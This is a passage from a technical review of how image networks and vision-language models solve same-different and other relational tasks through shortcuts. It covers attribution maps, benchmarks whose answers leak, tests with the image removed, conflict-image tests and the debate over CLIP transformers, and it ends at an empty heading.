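To measure how accurate an attribution map is, researchers need to know which part of the image matters. Arras and colleagues built a test for this, CLEVR-XAI, from computer-generated scenes with 3 to 10 solid objects on a plain grey surface. Its simpler part has 39,761 questions, each about a single object, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. They trained a Relation Network that answered 98% of these questions correctly, made maps of its correct answers, and calculated how much of the relevance fell on the object the question was about.

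| Method | Relevance on the object in question | Relevance on any object |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 85% | 96% |
| Integrated gradients, average-colour baseline | 71% | 97% |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 27% | – |
| Grad-CAM | 9% | 32% |

Changing the baseline for integrated gradients affected the results more than switching to LRP did. LRP was just as sensitive to its settings, and one of its rules did very poorly when used in every layer. The researchers chose the settings that gave each method its highest score on this test. Doing that requires knowing the right answer in advance, so maps in ordinary use may be less accurate.

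The test assumes that the network used the object in the question. To check this, Arras and colleagues repeated the test with questions about colour, where the answer is visible only on the object. The results hardly changed, with 87% for LRP, 70% for integrated gradients and 9% for Grad-CAM. But if a network used a shortcut instead of the object, an accurate map would highlight the part of the image used for the shortcut and get a low score. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* points out that people who judge maps by eye can also reject a correct map because it doesn't highlight what they expected.

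Different tests can also rank the methods differently. Arras and colleagues discuss an earlier study that scrambled networks' weights or training labels and checked whether the maps changed. Grad-CAM passed this test, but guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network, failed it. On CLEVR-XAI, guided backpropagation put 58% of its relevance on the right object, far more than Grad-CAM. These results are compatible because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong place.

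Attribution methods also disagree about the same network. *MAPS* (Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 attribution methods on 11 network architectures in an object-recognition task. Maps of the same image differed much more between methods applied to one network than between separately trained networks examined with one method. A single map that seems to show insideness may therefore reflect the method more than the network, so it would be worth checking whether other methods give the same pattern.

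CLEVR-XAI tests whether an attribution method finds the right objects, but not whether it reveals what the network does with them. Its more complex questions include comparisons between objects, and LRP still put 82% of its relevance on the objects those questions single out. A network that had learned a shortcut based on the positions of those objects could produce an equally good score.

### Grouping the maps of many images

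Someone who looks at only a few maps may miss a shortcut that the network uses on some images but not others. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called SpRAy to help find such shortcuts. It makes LRP maps for a large set of images, shrinks them to a common size and groups similar maps together. A person then looks at each group to work out what the network was using.

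Researchers used SpRAy to sort attribution maps from an older type of image classifier, which recognised horses in a widely used collection of photographs, into four groups. In one group the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other surroundings. In the remaining two it lay on a source tag, a line of text naming the photograph's source, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. The researchers had already noticed the tag in individual maps, and they confirmed its role by editing images. Removing it from horse pictures greatly weakened the classifier's answer, and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

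SpRAy also revealed a shortcut that the same researchers had missed when they inspected maps by hand. A neural network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make the pictures square, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's answers. In both cases, a map suggested an unexpected cue, and the researchers then tested it by changing the images. The equivalent test for insideness would be to move the small curve out of the large one.

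Insideness would probably be harder to find this way than a source tag. The tag is always near an edge of the picture, so the maps that highlight it look alike. Nested curves can appear anywhere, so their maps may look different even if the network treats them all the same way. Centring every map on the large curve might help.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested SpRAy on networks with known shortcuts. They used nine versions of five image sets, most with only 1,000 images for training and validation. In some versions, the shortcut agreed with the label on 98% of images. They wanted SpRAy to sort the images by whether the shortcut cue was present.

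| Shortcut cue | Versions in which the groups were usable |
|---|---|
| Brightness of the background | 2 of 2 |
| Opacity of a watermark | 1 of 2 |
| Colour tint that differed between two hospitals | 1 of 2 |
| Gender of the person, when the task was to recognise blond hair | 0 of 2 |
| Size of an ovarian follicle, when the task was to judge its maturity | 1 of 1 |

The result for follicle size suggests that SpRAy might also detect insideness, because both are geometric properties that no single pixel carries. However, Delzer and Bender knew which cue they were looking for and had to try many settings to get usable groups on some of the sets. They doubt that someone without that knowledge could have obtained the same groups. They also note that ordinary maps make it hard to judge how important cues are when they overlap in the image. Insideness and sameness overlap almost completely, since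 both involve the same two curves. SpRAy can avoid part of this problem by grouping maps of activity in deeper layers, where the network may represent the cues separately.

Newer methods also combine maps from many images, but some of the same difficulties remain. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups maps to show where in the image a shortcut recurs, but the researcher must name the suspected attribute beforehand. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) criticizes most work with maps for examining images one at a time and lacking statistical tests. Its method divides every image into blocks, ranks the blocks by relevance and tests whether the rankings differ between networks.

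Fixed blocks would not suit curves whose positions vary, but the same idea could work with regions that follow the shapes. The regions could be the small contour, the large contour, the area between them and the rest of the background. A researcher could compare a network trained on images where nesting predicts the label with one trained on images where it doesn't. Consistently higher relevance in the area between the contours in the first network would be better evidence of a position cue than a few striking maps, but it wouldn't show whether the cue was insideness or the spacing of the contours.

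Another method, TCAV, uses concepts that people can name instead of pixels. It uses example images to find a direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to a concept, then measures how sensitive the answer is to changes in that direction. In principle, "nested" could be such a concept. *Hide and Seek* (2026) tested TCAV by adding an artificial shortcut to between 0% and 100% of the images in two collections. As networks rely more on the shortcut, their sensitivity to the real concepts in the images should fall. TCAV's scores did not correlate significantly with reliance on the shortcut (0.27 on one collection and −0.42 on the other), but with only 11 shortcut levels per collection, the test could have missed a moderate relation. Researchers would need to show that the score for "nested" is high in networks deliberately trained to use insideness before treating a low score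 as a sign that a network doesn't use it.

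## Other documented shortcuts in visual relational tasks

Networks have also solved, or seemed to solve, visual tasks other than Problem 8 without using the intended relation. Stabinger and colleagues argue in their survey that every dataset then in use for testing relational reasoning had some flaw. The cues in the cases below include an exact match between two whole images and the position of the right answer in a list.

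### Whole-image matching in the Emergent Symbol Binding Network

Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020) introduced the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN) in *Emergent Symbols Through Binding in External Memory*. They designed it to learn rules, such as sameness, that hold for any objects. They used 100 small images, each of a different typographic character, and kept some characters out of training. The network received two images, one after the other, and had to classify them as showing the same character or different ones. Three harder tasks involved relations among more images.

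The ESBN's accuracy on new characters, averaged over ten training runs, was at least 95% in all four tasks. In the most extreme same-different test, it was trained on only two characters and tested on the other 98. Other networks, including a transformer, did well on new characters in some conditions but not in the most extreme ones. Webb and colleagues concluded that the ESBN had learned abstract rules, separate from the objects it had seen.

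The design keeps the images apart from the part of the network that makes the decision. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, z. A controller produces the answer but never receives z. The two parts interact only through a memory, which stores each image's z together with a "key" written by the controller. When a new image arrives, the network takes the dot product of its z with every stored z, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The controller then receives a blend of the keys, weighted towards the best matches, and a confidence value. For two images this value is

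c = σ(γ z₁·z₂ + β)

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and training sets γ and β.

With only two images, the memory holds a single key when the second image arrives. The controller wrote that key before it received any information about either image, so the key is the same for every pair. Only the confidence value varies, and the same-different decision therefore depends entirely on one number, z₁·z₂.

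The dot product compares whole images, not the objects in them. Two images that show the same shape in the same place are identical pixel for pixel, so any encoder, even one with random weights, will give them the same z. The controller then only has to learn which values of the dot product mean "same".

Puebla and Bowers discovered this when the ESBN failed to learn their same-different task with SVRT curves. In an appendix, they describe two simpler versions of the task, which both put each shape in a separate image, as the ESBN requires. The shapes were centred in one version and randomly positioned in the other. They trained ten copies of the network on each version.

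With centred shapes, the ESBN learned the task in fewer than 20 passes through the training images, then made no errors on any of the 13 sets of different-looking shapes. It learned nothing when the shapes were shifted. Puebla and Bowers compared the network's weights before and after training and found that the encoder had not changed, so all the learning had taken place in the controller.

They then showed pairs of random-noise images to the networks trained on centred shapes. The second image in each pair was a copy of the first with between 0 and 1,000 pixels inverted, and they tested 100 pairs for each number of inverted pixels. The probability that the networks assigned to "same" was almost 1 for exact copies and fell to almost 0 after a single pixel was inverted.

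A step in the original design may explain this sensitivity. Webb and colleagues normalised each number in z across the images of a problem, much as batch normalisation does across a batch of training images. If two images give the values a and b, their mean is (a + b)/2 and their standard deviation is |a − b|/2. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives +1 and −1 if a and b differ, however close they are. If they are equal, both results are 0. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and before any learned rescaling, the dot product is 0 for identical images and −n for images that differ in all n numbers. If Puebla and Bowers kept this step, even a one-pixel difference could have as large an effect on the controller as a completely different shape.

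Others had already found that shifts, noise and changes of background colour disrupt the ESBN. According to Puebla and Bowers, Webb and co-workers replied in 2023 that the model relies on an earlier process to separate the objects, and maintained that the model generalises rules systematically. Puebla and Bowers answer that the network failed even though their shifted shapes were already separated, with one in each image.

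This answers the reply as stated, but a defender could say that separating an object properly includes describing its shape independently of its position. The ESBN might work with such descriptions as input. The process that produces them would then do much of the shape comparison, and an exact match would still fail if one shape were larger or slightly redrawn.

Webb and colleagues later built a model along these lines, called Object-Centric Relational Abstraction. It separates the objects, records their features apart from their positions and compares the features with a dot product. In Puebla and Bowers's same-different test, it averaged 73.9% on the 13 unfamiliar sets, compared with 68.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50, so this design helped only a little.

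Unlike insideness, the ESBN's shortcut is itself a comparison, and it is always right on centred shapes. Tests on new shapes therefore made the shortcut look like an abstract rule, and only moving the shapes revealed it.

### Variety in relational match-to-sample

In relational match-to-sample, the subject sees a sample group of objects and has to choose which of two other groups has objects related in the same way. If the sample objects are all identical, the right choice is the other group of identical objects, even though those objects are new. Psychologists have used this task to test whether animals can compare relations.

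Some animals appeared to pass. As Webb and colleagues recount, Fagot and colleagues showed in 2001 that this success depended on visual entropy, a measure of variety. If pᵢ is the share of objects of type i in a group, its entropy in bits is

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For example, a group of 16 objects has an entropy of 0 bits if they are all identical and 4 bits if they are all different. An animal can use this difference to match uniform groups with uniform groups and varied groups with varied ones, without judging whether any two objects are the same.

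Webb and colleagues report that when pairs replace large groups as a control, only humans seem able to do the task with unfamiliar objects. Pairs weaken the entropy cue but do not remove it, because an identical pair has an entropy of 0 and a different pair has 1 bit. The animals' failure on pairs is good evidence that they had relied on large differences in variety. However, an animal or network that succeeded on pairs could still be using the same cue with greater sensitivity.

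### Leaks in the answers to matrix puzzles

A matrix puzzle is a three-by-three grid of images with the last one missing. The solver works out how features such as shape, size and number change along the rows or columns, then chooses the image that completes the grid, usually from eight options. The best-known examples are Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used intelligence test. The right answer depends on how the options relate to the grid, so someone who sees only the options should do no better than chance, which is 12.5% with eight options.

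As a control, researchers can train a network on the answer options without showing it the grid. If it scores well above chance (12.5%), the options alone contain information about the correct answer.

In a constructed example, the right answer is a large black star, and a program makes seven wrong answers by changing one feature of it at a time. Three differ in shape, two in size and two in colour, so five of the eight options are stars, six are large and six are black. Choosing the option with the most common shape, size and colour always gives the right answer, without looking at the grid.

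The program could close this leak by using two shapes, two sizes and two colours and offering all eight combinations. Each value would then appear in exactly four options, so no option would stand out.

Researchers have trained many networks on two large sets of computer-generated puzzles, Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM) and RAVEN. Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2022), in *A Review of Emerging Research Directions in Abstract Visual Reasoning*, report that RAVEN's answer options were biased and that later researchers corrected this in two new versions, I-RAVEN and RAVEN-FAIR. The three versions differ only in how their answer options are generated. The network CoPINet solved RAVEN almost perfectly but did much worse on I-RAVEN.

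Only the options changed, so they must have caused the drop. CoPINet had most likely exploited the bias, but the new wrong answers might also be harder to reject for a network that does use the grid. Answer-only tests on both versions help separate these explanations because they directly measure how much the options alone reveal the answer. The correction does not cover PGM, whose options come from a different program and need their own test.

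As with the identical-shapes control on SVRT, a high answer-only score shows what a network can learn from the leak, but doesn't establish how a network that was also given the grid chose its answers. The score does set a lower limit on how much the grid mattered. If the best answer-only rule is right on a share L of the puzzles and a network given both the grid and the answers is right on a share F, the network's choices must differ from the rule's on at least F − L of the puzzles. With L = 60% and F = 90%, the grid must have made a difference on at least 30% of them. The network may or may not have used the grid on the rest.

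Visual analogy puzzles can have a similar weakness. In a type that Małkiński and Mańdziuk describe, the top row of images follows a rule, such as an increase in number, and the solver must choose one of four options to complete the bottom row so that the same rule holds for a different kind of feature. If only the correct option makes the bottom row follow any rule, a network can ignore the top row and still answer every puzzle correctly.

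The puzzles' designers prevented this by adding wrong options that complete the bottom row with some other rule. When all four options follow some rule, the bottom row alone no longer identifies the answer. They found that even simple networks could learn to make analogies, without being redesigned, when trained on suitably chosen wrong options.

### Colour matching in vision-language models

*Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 vision-language models on 800 multiple-choice puzzles of eight kinds. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and open models from the Qwen, InternVL and LLaVA families. One kind of puzzle shows a figure made of cubes and asks which of four others is a rotated copy of it. This is in effect a same-different judgement that allows rotation. People were right 81% of the time, Gemini 35.6% and GPT-4o 32.7%. Guessing would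 give 25%.

Sinha and colleagues read the reasoning that GPT-4o wrote on puzzles from the benchmark and concluded that the model tended to rely on matching colours, alignment, or which option stood out, instead of transforming the shapes. Such cues would help little on the rotation puzzles, because the wrong options include mirror images, which have the same coloured cubes as the original, and figures with the colours in a different order.

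This conclusion comes from reading the model's explanations, not from changing the colours. The benchmark's program can draw the cube figures in several colours or in one, which could allow a better test. A model that relies on colour should do worse when all the cubes are the same colour, provided the two sets of puzzles are otherwise equally hard.

Another analysis by Sinha and colleagues fits less well with the idea that models match appearances. Each rotation and paper-folding puzzle has one wrong option that closely resembles the right one. A model that goes by overall resemblance should choose this lookalike in more than a third of its errors. They found no such tendency in the models' errors on either kind of puzzle (p = 0.44 and p = 0.52). When people made errors in paper folding, they did favour the lookalike (p = 0.014). The models could still be matching colours in a way this test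 doesn't detect, but they seem unlikely to favour similar-looking options in general.

These results are from an earlier generation of models, since GPT-4o dates from 2024. The more recent test by Minegishi and colleagues did not involve rotation or colour matching, but the gap it found between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini suggests that reliance on surface features can vary a lot even between models from one company.

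### Removing the image

A vision-language model can also answer correctly without using the image. Researchers check for this by removing the images and asking the same questions. A 2026 study of 3D reasoning ran this test on three open models, Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma4-31B and GLM-4.6V-Flash. Its questions were about objects built from 10 to 15 cubes, normally shown from two opposite sides. The table gives accuracy with images, then without them.

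| Question | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma4-31B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the object's silhouette symmetrical? | 57%, 57% | 56%, 56% | 58%, 58% |
| Is any column taller than a given height? | 90%, 77% | 83%, 23% | 78%, 23% |
| How many cubes are there? (free answer) | 40%, 0% | 35%, 0% | 22%, 34% |
| How many cubes are there? (five options, the third always right) | 92%, 56% | 78%, 100% | 80%, 87% |

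On the symmetry question, the models scored the same with and without the images. Without them, the models gave the same answer every time or almost every time, and that answer was correct slightly more than half the time. Their scores with images are therefore not evidence that they could judge symmetry.

The question about column height shows that the size of the drop can be misleading as a measure of how much a model depends on the images. Without images, Gemma and Qwen each gave the same answer for every object. Qwen's answer was right for 77% of the objects and Gemma's for the other 23%, which is why Gemma lost 60 percentage points and Qwen only 13. It is fairer to compare each model's accuracy with images to the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. By that measure, the images added 13 points for Qwen, 6 for Gemma and 1 for GLM.

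The researchers deliberately added the cue in the last row. They listed the five options in order of size, with the right number always third, and accuracy across 12 open models was on average 39 points higher than with free answers. Without the image, Gemma always chose the third option and so scored 100%. It scored only 78% with the image, so seeing the object sometimes led it to choose a wrong option.

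The study also tested four newer commercial models (GPT-5, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) with the images present. The models did worst relative to people when asked how many cubes there were of each colour. The best model gave a completely correct answer for 7.2% of the objects, compared with 93.3% for people. A model that always gave the same answer would rarely be right on this question, because the correct answer varies so much from one object to another.

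Removing the image detects only cues that lie outside it, such as the wording of the question, the order of the options or how often each answer is right. It would not expose an insideness shortcut, because the nesting is in the image. Hiding one of the two curves, by analogy with hiding the grid of a matrix puzzle, would not be a reliable test either, because that also removes the nesting. It could still reveal simpler cues, though. For example, if the large curve always lies near the centre of the image, the position of the small curve alone indicates whether the two are nested.

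### Written reasoning as evidence

Many vision-language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not reveal which cue they used. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, a model comparing rotated figures gives two of the options the same description, with the blue block at the bottom and the red block at the top. It then labels this arrangement the opposite of the original in one option and the same as the original in the other. Although the text is all about colour, the colours it mentions can't explain why the model treated the two options differently.

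Correct reasoning can be just as misleading. Sinha and colleagues used another language model to label each sentence of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's reasoning on the rotation puzzles. In 61.1% of cases, the Qwen model described the right transformation but then chose the wrong option or got the angles wrong. Someone who read only the description would have credited the model with a mental rotation that did not determine its answer.

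The 3D study found a similar gap between what a model can report and what it uses. After extra training, Qwen3.5-27B could often count the cubes of each colour correctly. The researchers asked it which colours were most common in objects for which its counts were exactly right. It answered correctly 40.8% of the time from the images, but 99.4% of the time when given its own counts as text.

However, writing out their reasoning changed how the three models in the image-removal test reached an answer. When they reasoned first, their average score on the multiple-choice counting question without images fell from 81% to 55%, because they chose the third option less often. A model's written reasoning may therefore describe one way of solving a problem while the model uses another when it answers directly.

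A model's written reasoning is most useful for suggesting which cue to test. For example, a model might write that two curves match "because the small one fits neatly inside the large one". This would be a good reason to suspect that it used insideness, but it might have compared the outlines and added the remark afterwards. Another model might depend on nesting without mentioning it. In both cases, researchers would need to test the model on altered images to find out whether it relies on insideness.

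## Testing with images on which the shortcut fails

The most direct way to find out whether a network compares shapes or relies on insideness is to test it on images for which the two rules give different answers. Researchers can draw new conflict images, in which nested shapes differ or separate shapes match, and count how many the network classifies correctly. They can also take an image that the network classifies correctly and change one thing about it, either deforming the inner shape while keeping it nested or moving it outside without changing its form.

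### Deforming the inner shape and moving it out

In a constructed example, a large curve with five bumps contains a small copy of itself, and a network correctly answers "same". The table shows how three possible rules would respond to changes in the small curve. The gap rule answers "same" only if the space between the two curves is fairly even all the way round.

| Image | Comparing shapes | Detecting nesting | Gap rule |
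|---|---|---|---|
| Small copy inside the large curve | Same | Same | Same |
| Small curve deformed but still inside | Different | Same | Different |
| Small copy moved outside, form unchanged | Same | Different | Different |
| Small curve deformed and moved outside | Different | Different | Different |

Either change alone turns the congruent image into a conflict image. Researchers need both tests, because a network that uses the gap rule passes the deformation test and fails only when the small curve is outside the large one. Such a network compares shapes in a way, but only when they are nested.

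The deformation has to be large enough for the network to detect. A network that compares shapes coarsely may miss one flattened bump and answer "same", just as a nesting detector would. Researchers can therefore increase the deformation in steps. At some point the coarse network should switch to "different", while a nesting detector should keep answering "same" for any shape that fits inside.

Moving the small curve also changes how widely the black pixels are spread, so if the network's answer changes, it relies on position in some way, but not necessarily on insideness. The horseshoe pairs described earlier can distinguish reliance on insideness from reliance on pixel spread.

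### Measuring reliance on the cue

The scores on conflict images also show how much a network relies on a cue. In a constructed example, a network follows insideness on a share r of images, whatever their type, and compares the shapes correctly on the rest. In training and in the standard test, 95% of the images are congruent. The network gets all of these right, but it gets a conflict image right only if it compares the shapes. Its accuracy on conflict images is therefore 1 − r, and its accuracy on the standard test is

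0.95 + 0.05(1 − r) = 1 − 0.05r

| Reliance on insideness (r) | Standard test | Conflict images | Equal numbers of congruent and conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 97.5% | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 95% | 0% | 50% |

A network that uses insideness half the time scores 97.5% on the standard test but only 50% on conflict images. Researchers may not need new images to discover this, because a standard test set of 10,000 images would already contain 500 conflict images that they could score separately.

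A score of 50% on conflict images could also come from guessing. To tell the difference, researchers can look at the congruent images, where a guessing network also scores 50% but this one scores 100%. The same comparison works for a network that makes mistakes when it compares shapes. If its comparisons are right with probability c, its accuracy is

- r + (1 − r)c on congruent images
- (1 − r)c on conflict images

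The difference between the two scores is r. For example, a network that scores 96% on congruent images and 56% on conflict images has r = 0.4, and its comparisons are right about 93% of the time (0.56/0.6). This estimate assumes that comparison is equally hard on both types of image. Each set also needs equal numbers of matching and different pairs, or a general tendency to answer "same" could look like reliance on insideness.

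The two changes to the small curve can test whether a network simply mixes shape comparison with insideness. Suppose the network answers correctly on nested matching pairs, using insideness on a share r of the images and comparison on the rest. Deforming the inner curve should then change its answer on a share 1 − r of the images, and moving the curve out should change it on a share r. The two shares should add up to 1, so a total far from 1 rules out a simple mixture. The total is 2 for a network that uses the gap rule, because both changes alter its answer, and 0 for a network that always answers "same".

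Even when the total is 1, r is only a summary of the network's behaviour. A real network may weigh both cues on every image, and insideness may determine its answer only when the shapes are hard to tell apart. Its r would then be higher on conflict images with similar shapes than on those with very different ones.

### Conflict images with colour and texture

No published study seems to have used these tests to look for insideness in a same-different task. The closest example concerns colour and texture. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, trained vision transformers on pairs of coloured, textured shapes. The two objects in a pair either matched in colour, texture and shape or differed in all three, so colour alone always gave the right answer. The researchers then tested the networks on pairs that matched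 in only some of these properties, which counted as different.

One transformer started from random weights, and the others from the weights of CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million images with their captions. Some of the CLIP networks trained on the coloured shapes and others on the same shapes in plain grey. The table shows how often each network answered "same".

| What matched | Random start, coloured shapes | CLIP start, coloured shapes | CLIP start, grey shapes |
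|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Shape only | 15% | 1% | 4% |
| Colour only | 86% | 12% | 0% |
| Texture and shape | 16% | 9% | 24% |
| Colour and texture | 96% | 89% | 2% |
| Everything | 97% | 100% | 100% |

The transformer that started from random weights was about 91% accurate on ordinary test images, but it relied almost entirely on colour. With colour and texture held fixed, changing whether the shapes matched changed its rate of "same" answers by at most one percentage point. The CLIP transformer trained on coloured shapes made almost no errors on ordinary images, but it classified 89% of the pairs with matching colour and texture but different shapes as "same". The version trained on grey shapes misclassified only 2% of these pairs.

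It's debatable whether the networks trained on coloured shapes were wrong, because nothing in their training showed that shape mattered more than colour. In the insideness example, 5% of the training images are conflict images, and their labels show which rule is right. A network that follows insideness on new conflict images has therefore failed to learn something those labels showed.

Researchers can also remove a cue instead of reversing it, and this sometimes shows that a model did not rely on the cue. In the matching task of Minegishi and colleagues, the correct option used a single shape throughout, like each of the samples, while the wrong option mixed shapes from different samples. A vision-language model could have picked the option with uniform shapes without working out the pattern in size or colour. The researchers rebuilt the wrong option from a single shape, so this cue no longer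 helped. Qwen3.5-9B, the only model in the comparison with much room to improve, chose correctly 89.3% of the time before the change and 89.6% after it, so its earlier score did not depend on the uniform shapes.

### Shapes with a new look

Researchers must suspect a particular cue to design a conflict test, but an out-of-distribution test can show that a network depends on some feature of its training shapes even if nobody has guessed which one. None of the following studies varied nesting, so they do not show whether the networks would use insideness.

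Baker and colleagues made 20,000 images for their same-different experiment from only 20 curved shapes, varying their positions and sizes, and held back a fifth of the images for testing. They used AlexNet and ResNet-50, as in their enclosure test. AlexNet reached 54.4% accuracy when they trained only its last layer and 82.2% when they trained all its weights. ResNet-50 reached 49.7% after 10 passes through the training images and 56.0% after 70.

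AlexNet's accuracy fell from 82.2% when it was tested on other shapes. On 60 images of new curves made by the same method, it scored 58%, and random guessing would score at least that high about 12% of the time. On 60 images of rectangles, where the task was to judge whether their proportions matched, it answered "same" every time and scored 50%. Six students who learned from 150 of the training images reached about 90% and did about as well on both kinds of new shapes.

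AlexNet may have learned particular pairs of shapes. Twenty shapes form only 20 matching pairs and 190 non-matching pairs, and the held-back images used the same 20 shapes. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that the network learned which local features tend to occur together. ResNet-50's failure was probably due more to its training than to its architecture, since Funke and colleagues successfully trained the same architecture on SVRT's same-different problems. Their training images contained newly drawn curves instead of a fixed set of 20 shapes.

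Training a network on new curves in every image doesn't guarantee that it learns a general rule either. Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, trained ResNets with 18 to 152 layers on 28,000 images from SVRT problem 1, then tested them on nine sets of images with other kinds of shapes. They measured AUC, the probability that a network gives a random "same" image a higher "same" score than a random "different" image. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. All the networks scored above 0.9 on new images of the original kind. The table shows ResNet-50's AUC on the nine other sets.

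| ResNet-50's AUC | Kind of shapes |
|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | Irregular polygons, regular polygons, open outlines |
| Between 0.7 and 0.8 | Outlines two pixels thick, polygons with one of the pair scrambled |
| 0.7 or lower | Randomly coloured outlines, filled shapes, arrows, angular lines that differ only by reflection |

The networks did best on the shapes that looked most like the training images. Deeper networks showed much the same pattern. When Puebla and Bowers trained on nine of the ten kinds and tested on the tenth, performance improved overall, but every network still did poorly on the angular lines.

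Puebla and Bowers then trained the networks on all ten kinds and tested them on four more: rectangles, straight lines, connected squares and connected circles. AUC was between 0.7 and 0.8 on rectangles and lower on the other three. In most errors, the networks judged a "different" pair to be the same.

Puebla and Bowers (2023), in *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory*, tested a ResNet-50 and five newer or more specialised networks, and none was accurate on every kind of shape. In a fuller 2024 study, they trained seven networks on SVRT curves and tested them on all 13 altered sets. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 99.0% on the original kind of shape to an average of 68.9% on the altered sets. GAMR, which shifts its attention between parts of the image and stores information from them in a memory, had the highest average, 79.8%. A CLIP transformer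 averaged 72.7%.

The networks did not all fail on the same shapes. GAMR did worst on filled shapes, which the CLIP transformer handled well, so no single property of the images explains all the failures.

A later network, described in *Mind the Gap* (Kolner, Ortner and colleagues, 2024), did better on the same 13 sets, with an average accuracy of 89.6%. It was weakest on straight lines and rectangles. The network finds the places in an image that differ most from their surroundings, such as corners, and processes them one at a time, passing on the content and location of each place separately. The same decision-making part averaged 66.2% when the researchers gave it the whole image in patches instead. They did not pretrain the network on other images, so choosing where to look can apparently help even without large-scale pretraining.

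### The dispute over CLIP transformers

Tartaglini and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion about CLIP transformers than Puebla and Bowers did. They trained each copy of the model on one of four kinds of images and tested it on all four. One kind, called "squiggles", consisted of closed curves like those in SVRT. Each score is the median of five training runs.

| Trained on | Squiggles | Handwritten characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs of objects |
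|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Handwritten characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs of objects | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

The transformer trained on squiggles averaged 97.8% accuracy on the other three kinds of image. The one trained on photographs made almost no errors on photographs or coloured shapes but was at chance on squiggles. The conflict test suggests this is because networks trained on coloured objects can rely on colour and texture, which squiggles lack. A network trained on squiggles has little to compare except shape.

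The CLIP transformers also did well on realistic images of 3D objects on a table, typically scoring 80% to 90% without further training. Matching objects in these images could be turned differently and never matched pixel for pixel, so the transformers, unlike the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, cannot have been checking for exact copies.

Puebla and Bowers's average of 72.7% appears to contradict this success. The two studies started from the same type of pretrained transformer but differed in several ways:

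| | Tartaglini and colleagues | Puebla and Bowers (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines in training | 3 pixels thick | 1 pixel thick |
| Training images | 6,400 | 28,000 |
| Length of training | 70 passes | Until 99% accuracy on held-out images, up to 100 passes |
| Main tests | Characters, coloured shapes, photographs | 13 kinds of simple shapes |
| Reported score | Median of 5 runs | Mean of 10 runs |

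The choice of median over mean matters because one of the five runs on squiggles generalised much worse than the others, and a single outlying run affects the mean much more than the median.

The test images probably matter more. Two random photographs of objects usually look very different, whereas two rectangles in Puebla and Bowers's "different" pairs may differ by only four pixels in width or height. Puebla and Bowers objected that Tartaglini and colleagues had tested only nine of the 13 altered sets and had left out some of the hardest. The current version of Tartaglini and colleagues' paper includes all 13. Their squiggle-trained transformer did almost perfectly on seven but fell clearly short on the other six (arrows, angular lines and the four sets left out earlier). Puebla and Bowers's CLIP transformer did not reach a high score on seven of the 13, so the two studies found fairly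 similar numbers of difficult sets.

The papers disagree more about what the failures mean. Tartaglini and colleagues argue that the transformer does compare shapes, answering "same" when their similarity exceeds a learned threshold. They think it learned too low a threshold because it trained on squiggles, and different squiggles are rarely much alike. This is consistent with its results on rectangles, straight lines, connected squares and connected circles, where it answered "same" for at least 99.95% of the images.

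With such answers, accuracy is about 50%, but AUC can be much higher because it depends only on how the scores are ranked. On connected circles, the average score for "same" was 4.0 when the shapes matched and 3.2 when they differed, so the network distinguished them to some extent. Puebla and Bowers reported accuracy in 2024, while Tartaglini and colleagues reported AUC for these sets, so the same behaviour can count as a failure in one study and a partial success in the other.

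Tartaglini and colleagues tested the threshold account by showing the transformer single objects and measuring how similar its internal responses to different objects were. The transformer performed poorly on the sets where these responses were most alike. Arrows were an exception, because it also did badly on them even though its responses were less alike. They chose the cutoff between high and low similarity after seeing the results.

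Reflection explains some of the remaining errors. In the sets with angular lines and connected squares, the two shapes in a "different" pair are mirror images. Tartaglini and colleagues made new "different" pairs by reflecting one object from left to right. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 77.1% on squiggles and from 97.7% to 51.6% on characters, because the network often treated mirror images as the same. CLIP's original training may have encouraged this, since image models are often trained on flipped images. Whether mirror images should count as the same depends on the task, and the squiggles used in training included no mirrored pairs from which the network could learn this.

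One result from Puebla and Bowers suggests that a badly set threshold isn't the whole explanation. They also trained the CLIP transformer on nine kinds of shapes at once, including arrows and angular lines. This should have taught the network to use a stricter threshold and treat mirror images as different, but it still did poorly on the four remaining kinds. However, the network reached the 99% stopping point on its first pass through the images, so it may have had little time to change. Longer training on the same nine kinds would be a fairer test.

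The evidence suggests that the squiggle-trained transformer did learn to compare shapes, though only coarsely. It worked on objects that looked nothing like squiggles, which a rule tied to the look of the training shapes would not do. It was much less reliable when different shapes were nearly alike or mirrored, so its near-perfect scores on photographs do not show that it can make fine comparisons.

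### Architecture and training

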